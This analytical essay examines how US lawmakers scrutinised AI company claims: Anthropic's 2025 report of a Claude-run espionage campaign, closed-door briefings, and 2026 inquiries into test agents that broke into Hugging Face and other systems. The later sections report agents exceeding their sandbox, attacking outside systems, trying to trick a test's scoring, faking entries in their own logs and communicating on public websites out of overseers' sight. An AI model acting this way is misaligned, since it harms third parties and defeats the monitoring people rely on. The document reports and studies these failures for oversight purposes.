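Companies that expose hacking campaigns often publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the campaign had also hit them.

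Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that in terms of usable intelligence "there's nothing in the report". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that another specialist, who writes as djnn, found none of the details a defender would expect, including file fingerprints and the tools used. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign, but wrote that nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools.

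The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published in October, which also described a hacking group with suspected links to China. Volexity gave indicators of the group's activity and cited the campaign's pace and some nonsensical decisions as reasons for thinking the group was using language models. It had inferred the use of AI from the attacks it saw. Anthropic had seen the AI being used but had to infer who was behind it and what happened on the targets' systems. Both kinds of evidence about the same campaign would have been far more convincing.

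Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that this was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Such caution can be reasonable, because attackers also read these reports and may abandon a server once they know defenders are looking for it. But CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state hacking, evidently judging that the benefit to defenders outweighed that risk.

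The private sharing provided a check on Anthropic's account, because a firm with the indicators could search its own network and might find contradictory evidence. But its findings would stay private unless it chose to publish them. The omission probably mattered more to people deciding whether to believe the report than to well-defended organisations, since Beaumont himself said that the techniques already had "existing detections".

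Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun thought Anthropic wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Meta releases open models, so it also had an interest in the argument. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a better objection. She thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build its own, and she suspected that the hackers wanted to be noticed. Her doubts concern the group's motives, and it could still have been Chinese. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, *The New York Times* reported that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

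The technical claim was plausible because, earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar system that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The doubts were mainly about how much of this campaign Claude had carried out and who had directed it.

### The invitation and the witness

On 26 November three Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino, Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, asked Amodei to testify. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) summarised Anthropic's report at length, including Claude's errors. The chairmen also wrote in their own voice that the incident "demonstrates" what a well-resourced state hacking group can do with American AI. The letter's 12 footnotes cite only two sources, Anthropic's report and a *Wall Street Journal* article published the same day. The chairmen did not request any documents.

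Graham testified instead of Amodei, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives no reason. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reports that the committee had also invited Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering, instead.

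Graham was well qualified to explain what Claude could do, because his team tests its hacking abilities. But Klein's team had investigated the campaign, so Klein would have been a better witness on the evidence. Amodei could have answered for the decision to keep the indicators private. Members did not comment on the substitution during the hearing.

### What Graham added

The most useful addition was in Graham's written statement, where he gave three reasons for attributing the campaign to China. He cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location. The targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

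Klein had told CyberScoop most of this in November and said he could not disclose all the evidence. The network evidence is probably the strongest, but Graham gave no details of it. Working hours are weaker evidence because Taiwan, Singapore and several other places share China's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep the same hours.

Naming a holiday would have narrowed the list, but neither man did. China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and 1 October. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and banned the accounts over the next ten days. The quiet day may have come during earlier preparations, or Anthropic may have counted a minor observance as a holiday. Graham could have cleared this up by naming the date, without telling the attackers anything new.

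He also wrote that an automated system had first flagged the campaign and that most of the break-in attempts had failed. He gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of ten people under one human operator. The campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques, and Anthropic had shared its indicators with other leading AI companies.

Graham left out some of his written caveats when he spoke, as Amodei had in 2023. He told members that only a handful of attacks had succeeded, but his opening remarks did not give the reasons for the attribution or mention the model's fabrications. In his written testimony, he had called the fabrications a critical limitation because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed to have found.

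Graham also used the campaign to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He wrote that the hackers "had to use our systems" because American policy had limited China's computing power, and that this allowed Anthropic to catch them. This may be true, but he gave no evidence of why the group chose Claude. He also wrote in the same statement that many available models could soon carry out such an attack. Two Democrats, Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner, criticised President Trump's decision to allow sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Magaziner cited the campaign as a reason to stop them. Anthropic's unpublished evidence was now being used to support a policy that the company wanted and that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

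### What members asked

Eight members asked questions, but none asked how Anthropic knew that the hackers were Chinese, how it had calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure, or why it had not published the indicators. The closest questions were about detection. Magaziner asked why it had taken about two weeks to notice the attack, and Graham described how the hackers had hidden their location and disguised their purpose. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said both, since automated measures had prompted a human investigation.

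Two Republicans asked questions that could have identified an independent source, though apparently not for that purpose. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank its staff. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Dale Strong asked how much the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with that either. Anthropic had written that it coordinated with the authorities. If Graham had named an agency, members could have asked its officials whether they had seen the logs and whether they agreed with the attribution to China.

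Some members went beyond the evidence. Magaziner said that China had just launched the first AI-powered cyberattack "against U.S. organizations", and Ogles called the campaign an attempt to undermine the United States. Another witness, the venture capitalist Michael Coates, wrote that the targets were "across the United States", citing Anthropic's post, which does not include this claim. Graham described the targets in his statement as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic had not identified any American victim. Graham did not correct these remarks, but he did correct Luttrell's impression that the hackers had broken into Anthropic.

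Anthropic's report had been public for 34 days when Graham testified, and the trade press had carried the main objections. This was a better order than in 2023, when Anthropic published its account of the biology study only after Amodei had testified. It gave the subcommittees a better chance to test the claims, but they did not use it. A member could have read Easterly's comments aloud and asked Graham to respond. The form that Graham filled in about his funding did not help either, because it does not cover evidence.

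### What Google could confirm

In his written statement, *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), Hansen reported that Google had seen attackers "experimenting with" malicious software that uses AI models while it runs. In his opening remarks, he said they were "deploying" it, which sounds more advanced. He called the development "nascent" both times.

This made Anthropic's account more believable without confirming it. Hansen referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" and did not claim to know about it independently. But Graham had written that Anthropic shared its indicators with other leading AI laboratories, and Google runs one of the largest. Members could have asked Hansen whether Google had received the indicators and whether its investigators had found a match. Google had invested in Anthropic, so its answer would not have been entirely independent, but it had its own threat analysts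 and records to check.

After the hearing, James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, sent Graham a question for the record asking how to make sure that AI safety measures keep up as quantum computing develops. Graham recommended more government testing of models, formal channels for sharing intelligence about threats, and strong export controls on chips, all of which had been in his testimony. He again cited the campaign as proof that hackers were already probing the leading models. A question for the record could have elicited a number or a name, but Walkinshaw's was about a different subject.

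LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that the subcommittees had no concrete legislative proposals before them at the hearing, but two Democrats brought up legislation. LaMonica McIver described her bill on preparing workers for AI, and Thanedar urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. Ogles suggested a bipartisan working group.

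### The hearing of 4 June 2026

In November 2025, SC Media advised patience because victims needed time to investigate and governments are careful about naming the country behind an attack. A year later, no government agency, victim or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since victims of espionage often prefer silence and officials may have confirmed it in private. Staff of the Homeland Security Committee, for example, received classified briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI in April 2026.

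The subcommittee that Ogles chairs held another hearing on AI and hacking on 4 June 2026. Anthropic did not send a witness, and nobody mentioned the 2025 campaign by name, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, came closest to confirming Anthropic's account when he said that "state-linked actors" had already used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack. He did not name a case or a source, and he may have been repeating what Anthropic had published, since it is a member of the forum.

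Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that in a separate case Google had recently found criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It was the first such case Google had seen, and the criminals had not used the newest models. Her account supports the broader warning that AI is helping hackers. It also weakens Graham's suggestion that the Chinese group had no alternative to Claude, although models had improved between the two cases.

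Much of the June hearing was about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. Ogles said the most advanced such model had gone to about 50 large companies instead of the public so that they could repair their systems first. Magaziner said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of flaws they had not known about. He did not name them, but his second-hand account is still better corroboration than anyone has offered for the 2025 campaign, because the institutions had tried the model on their own systems and could have found that it did not work. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, cited Anthropic's figures that it had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with Mythos and that only 6 per cent had been fixed. The maker of each program can tell whether a reported flaw is real.

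Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that most cyberattacks on critical infrastructure go unreported because CISA had still not finished its first rule requiring operators to report them. She asked how Congress could make informed decisions without knowing what attackers were hitting. The rule might cover some of the banks and chemical manufacturers that Anthropic described, if they operate in the United States. Their reports would give officials an account of the break-ins that did not come from Anthropic.

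## Private and classified briefings

Companies that withhold evidence from the public often offer to show it to officials in a closed briefing, as Amodei did in his written statement of July 2023. Such a briefing can test a claim better than a hearing if someone in the room has the skill and access to find out whether the claim is wrong. The briefer can bring the test questions, the scores and the model.

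### The test tubes at the White House

Anthropic briefed US officials on its biology study in 2023, but nobody has published the officials' names or what they were shown. Two weeks before Amodei testified, senators attended their first briefing on AI, where the speakers included the director of national intelligence, the deputy secretary of defense and the White House science director (SiliconANGLE, 2023). It is not publicly known whether any of the three had seen Anthropic's results and could have given senators a second opinion.

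Rocco Casagrande, whose firm did Anthropic's red teaming, also briefed White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law, he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article, Dance describes what is almost certainly the same box but credits someone else with the chatbot work. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It gave accurate instructions and listed raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and an unnamed colleague took them to a White House meeting. If this version is right, the model was OpenAI's, and the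 box was not evidence for Anthropic's claims about Claude.

The demonstration showed that a chatbot could help someone get from a question to a set of ingredients, but not how much the chatbot had contributed. Amodei's warning was about people who, unlike Esvelt, could not recognise a wrong answer. Neither article mentions an attempt to do the same with a search engine.

Officials could probably have checked by repeating the prompts in ChatGPT, which anyone could use, and asking one of the government's biologists who work with dangerous pathogens to grade the answers. Neither article says whether they did. Bloomberg published its account in August 2024, nine months after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. If the box influenced the order's sections on biology, the public had no chance to question it at the time.

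Like Casagrande, Esvelt had commercial ties to AI companies, since he has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. But a demonstration that ChatGPT would help cause a pandemic was not good publicity for OpenAI.

### The Senate forum of September 2023

According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised a series of closed forums on AI because he thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September 2023, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft (Akin Gump, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum*, 2023).

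Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that engineers had recently tested Llama 2 for him. Meta had released the model that July for anyone to download. Harris said that after some prompting, it gave detailed instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly replied that anyone could find such information online. Two senators who were present and another person familiar with the forum described Harris's claim to reporters.

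Harris reported that a model would produce a dangerous answer in red-teaming, and Zuckerberg claimed that people could do just as well without the model. Both could have been right. To find out, someone would have had to make the same request with a search engine and ask a microbiologist to compare the results, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

This is the only one of the four episodes in which a briefer is known to have faced a well-informed opponent. The claim was also the easiest to test, because any company in the room could have downloaded Llama 2 and, given Harris's prompts, repeated the exercise within days. OpenAI and Google had a commercial reason to do so, since they sold access to closed models that competed with Meta's free one.

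The participants decided what became public. Zuckerberg published his opening remarks (Zuckerberg, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023), but he had prepared them beforehand, so they do not include his answer to Harris. Schumer announced several points of agreement, including that government should play a role in regulating AI. Harris gave his own account on his organisation's podcast (Harris, Barcay and Raskin, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*). The podcast's page carries a correction to his claim that GPT-3 could not find security vulnerabilities in code. A similar mistake inside the forum would have gone uncorrected unless someone in the room noticed it.

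Some lawmakers complained that the talks were private (Spectrum News 1, *Gates, Zuckerburg, Musk, other tech giants join senators in closed-door AI forum*, 2023). Josh Hawley objected that the forum was not a real hearing and called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, 2023). Yet nobody at the public hearing in July, including Hawley, had asked Amodei whether a search engine would have done as well. Zuckerberg raised that objection in the closed forum, presumably because his company had something to lose.

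### Classified briefings for House staff, April 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on the same Thursday in late April 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee aide said the briefings covered both companies' recent models, what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and the White House memo on Chinese distillation.

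Nobody has disclosed what the companies showed, whether the staff saw a model working, or which claims the staff questioned. The companies briefed the staff separately, so neither had to make its case in front of the rival best able to challenge it. The staff probably could not test such a model themselves, but both companies were working with federal agencies to give the agencies access, and the staff could later have asked them whether the models did what the companies claimed.

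OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one at the White House. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, also hosted private roundtables with technology executives.

Members reacted more openly to a separate briefing the same week, which showed how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican, told reporters that what he had seen "with just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Andy Ogles, another Republican, said most of it was "readily off the shelf and easy to access". If he was right, members could have let outsiders check the demonstration by naming the models used, without repeating the answers.

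### The Sanders briefing, September 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had already proposed pausing AI development, invited his colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that it would last an hour and have three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

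Critics were to brief senators in September at a private meeting convened by Bernie Sanders. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The companies had briefed staff in April with no known critic present. Sanders does not appear to have published a list of the senators who came to the September briefing.

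Cotra was the speaker best placed to give senators evidence rather than opinion because she had examined the incident herself. Her fellow investigators had published a report three weeks earlier, so senators' staff could compare her statements with it. They could not do this for Anthropic's 2023 briefings or the classified briefings in April. OpenAI could have disputed her account in detail only if it knew what she had told the senators.

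The other two speakers told the press their conclusions. As he left, Hinton warned that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost. Like Amodei in his 2023 forecast, Hinton gave a date without defining what would happen by then. Tegmark told Fox that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the agency that approves drugs (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

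Sanders had earlier put Tegmark on a public panel, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panellists agreed that Hinton had not overstated the danger when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Holding a panel in public does not ensure that it includes an opposing view, but it does let people who were not invited reply.

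A week after the private briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders was already planning such a bill before the briefing, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had reported the previous week. Separate bipartisan negotiations on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

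### The case for closed doors

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A model like Mythos Preview finds flaws that software makers have not yet repaired, and publicly describing such a flaw would help attackers until it is fixed. The recipe behind the test tubes would stay dangerous for much longer.

People may also speak more freely in private. A company can admit a failure without revealing it to competitors or to lawyers suing it, and members can ask basic questions without appearing foolish on television. Schumer said in 2023 that Congress lacked the decades of experience with AI that it had with health care or defence. A member who does not know what a model is will learn little in five minutes of public questioning. Garbarino said in 2026 that private meetings help make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

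Closed briefings are also quick to arrange. Sanders's invitation was public a week before his event, and House staff heard about Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still keeping it from the public.

These are good reasons to hold a briefing before or alongside a public hearing, but weaker reasons to replace the hearing, because much of what a committee needs to judge a claim, such as the number of attempts and the baseline, would be neither dangerous nor embarrassing to disclose.

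### The case against

A briefer chooses what the audience sees. Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a dangerous question only one time in 50. A briefer who asks it 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer to show officials. The transcript would be genuine, but officials would probably think the model far more reliable than it is. An independent specialist would know to ask how many attempts had failed. A briefer who wanted to reassure officials could just as easily show them a refusal.

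Without a transcript, it is almost impossible to check a briefing later. The Senate printed Amodei's written and spoken testimony, so anyone can compare the two and score his forecast after three years, but there is no comparable transcript of what Anthropic told officials that year. A briefer also takes less legal risk than a witness. The false statements law covers a committee's investigations and reviews, and the April briefings may have been neither, since the aide described them as "proactive engagement". Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what anyone had said.

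A closed meeting can still leave a useful record. Casagrande's written statement for one of Schumer's later forums covers his firm's tests. A House Oversight subcommittee also held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, where individual members raised concerns that are reported in an article on Rep. Min's website.

Committee staff also have a reason not to press too hard, because a company that briefs them voluntarily can stop. The majority could issue a subpoena instead, but it would then probably lose the informal access that made the briefings useful.

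### What a persuaded member can say

Members who change their minds after a classified briefing cannot lawfully describe the evidence to their constituents. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But each chamber can punish its members for disclosing classified information, and few would risk their careers to explain a vote on AI.

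Members are usually freer to talk after an unclassified private briefing than after a classified one, but they have little evidence to share. They may have seen a screen for ten minutes and kept no copy. Pfluger said that what he had seen was scary, but voters could not tell from this whether the model often gave such answers or whether a search engine would have given the same ones. Meanwhile, the briefer can publicise the audience's reaction, as Amodei did in his 2023 testimony.

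On the evening of the Sanders briefing, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his bill requiring AI companies to build in a kill switch for shutting down their models. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The next day Paul said Congress should first hear from people in the industry, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy had warned that a model could become "the Terminator" (The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026)). If Cotra gave senators stronger evidence that afternoon than she had published, they could have answered Paul only by citing her published work or by asking him to trust their account of a private meeting.

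A member who leaves unconvinced has the same difficulty, because explaining why the evidence was weak would mean describing it. Until they describe it, the public will hear mainly from colleagues who found it frightening.

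## Congress asks for the logs of the 2026 agent break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name, during tests run by an outside contractor.

In the earlier cases, companies had mostly told Congress about dangers from other people, and members took their word for the details. Now the companies were reporting their own failures, and within three weeks members were asking for the original records. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with a technical report that Hugging Face published on 29 July, which contained code and traces from its own systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Nobody could make a similar comparison for Anthropic's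 account without knowing who the three organisations were.

### What members asked for

In the first and least demanding letter, on 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Sam Altman for a briefing. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they worried that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They set no deadline and requested no documents, although Ogles, as a chairman, was the signatory best placed to demand them.

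Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House Democrats went much further on 10 August, sending OpenAI 23 questions. Twenty-two of them also signed a letter asking Anthropic 17 questions. The lawmakers asked for the public release of the logs, which record what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. They gave both companies until 24 August.

Many of the questions could be answered with just a number, a date or a name. Members asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, how the company had classified the models under its own safety framework, when it had done so, and who had decided. They also asked for the exact task prompt, the scoring rules and the models' reasoning, or at least a detailed description of that reasoning.

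Anthropic had classed its incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures because, it said, the models believed the internet they could reach was simulated. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members noted that the evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the belief in another way, such as by rerunning the tests under changed conditions.

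Three weeks later, Anthropic gave a different diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributing the incidents to poor operational security and also to two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs that the internet was real in ways that let them keep believing it was simulated. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it was still working out how much the models had known, partly by re-running them with targeted changes. The letter may not have caused the change in diagnosis, but the members had identified the weakness in Anthropic's first account.

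Other questions were less useful. Members asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" the break-ins would not happen again. No company could honestly promise that, and a promise would not have been evidence.

### Why the Democrats could only ask

The companies could ignore these letters without legal penalty. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena without Republican help. Even Ramirez, who signed both of Casar's letters to the companies, could not schedule a hearing of her own subcommittee.

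Nineteen Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson that day for hearings under oath, and 17 of them also wrote to the companies. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a light-touch approach to regulation. In *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, Stanciuc (2026) saw no sign on the day the letters went out that Johnson had changed his mind.

### What OpenAI published

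On 26 August, two days after Casar's deadline, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that answered some of the questions, especially those about dates.

The most damaging passages describe warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made changes, and testing resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in began the next day, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

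OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The admission is believable because a company that may face lawsuits has good reason not to make it. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

Forlini reported that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. The hacking test, ExploitGym, comes with standard prompts that companies can use or adapt, so publishing OpenAI's version probably would not have helped attackers. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the prompt.

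OpenAI's account of the June alert also omits the messages in which staff discussed what to do. Readers learn that staff let the test continue but can't judge whether the mistake was understandable or careless.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders see some of the logs. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

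Wijk and colleagues also corrected a common explanation of the attack, found in press accounts and Casar's letter, that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. In their account, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. If a company had misunderstood the motive, readers could not have learned this from its summary.

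The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two. After they pointed out gaps in the first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and estimated that these covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

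They could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its handling of the incident. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it barely addresses the question of negligence that Casar had raised, and Congress had only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

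Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The researchers said they had noticed no case of the model misleading them on purpose but could not rule it out.

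The logs were also less reliable than members may have assumed. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries they had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the description of the review's scope and terms. It limited the published version to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

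### The replies and Casar's answer

Anthropic answered Casar on 24 August, and OpenAI answered a week later. On 2 September Casar told each company that its reply was "insufficient". In his letter to Altman, he wrote that OpenAI had mostly referred him to its own publications, the METR and Redwood review, and reports by other companies.

| Request | OpenAI by 2 September | Anthropic by 2 September |
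|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Detailed | Some dates |
| Task prompt and scoring rules | Described, not released | Not released |
| Models' reasoning | Excerpts in the outside review | Described in part |
| Count of other unauthorised actions in the past year | None | None |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts, shown to three outside researchers | Not released; METR review planned |

Casar listed nine areas that OpenAI had left open. The most important was the number of earlier incidents, because a recurring failure calls for a different response from Congress than a single one. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but had not told him how many there were or described them. He also wanted to know whether OpenAI had told any law enforcement or government agency, and what had happened to the passwords and data its agents had taken.

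He was unfair on one point, writing that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both the June and July alerts. That is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and made changes before resuming two days later, though the changes did not work.

After Anthropic told Casar that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, Casar (2026) asked which models, dates and kinds of test these covered. A reader who does not know how many runs Anthropic left out cannot tell whether three incidents was the true total. Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior", saying that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assertion without the logs.

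An outside evaluator could have tested that assurance without the logs by repeating the tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI did give a figure for a similar claim, reporting that its public safeguards made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Casar gave both companies a new deadline of 15 September.

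### The case for keeping the logs back

In the published review, the usual reason for OpenAI's limits was intellectual property. This reason has some merit, because the unedited reasoning of a leading model is close to what OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting by deception. Publishing 1,300 transcripts would have given that reasoning to every competitor. The logs would also have revealed working attack methods, and could have exposed data from Hugging Face and other companies that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's stated reason for saying little was that its analysis was unfinished and it wanted both its own study and METR's to be thorough.

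Casar answered that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He was right about that, but demanding public release made it easier for the companies to refuse. A committee can receive sensitive documents in confidence. If members had asked for the logs on those terms, OpenAI could not have objected that competitors and hackers would read them. The members would then have needed to choose their own specialists to read the logs, since three specialists with a great deal of computing power had struggled to read them.

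Neither commercial secrecy nor security explains why the counts and dates are missing. Knowing how many times a model had left its test environment in the past year would not help a hacker, and a competitor would learn very little from it.

Members asked for far more than senators had in 2023, when nobody asked even how many questions were in Anthropic's biology study. They also received more, including a company's dated account of its own mistakes and a review by outsiders who had read some of the raw records. But the companies still decided what to hand over. Wijk and colleagues wrote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

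### The senators' inquiries

On 9 September, two senators who had questioned Amodei in 2023 sent Altman separate letters. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, had asked then whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused its outside reviewers anything, why it had limited the period of their review, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole episode.

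He had new grounds for asking. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's were communicating. The posts were public, so this evidence did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. Reuters found more than ten other sites that the agents had used the same way (*OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*). These discoveries gave weight to Casar's unanswered question about whether OpenAI had identified everything its models had done.

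Blumenthal also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier and described as "less monitorable". If a model writes out less of its reasoning, or disguises it, investigators will learn less from its logs, even if Congress obtains them. He asked for answers by 24 September.

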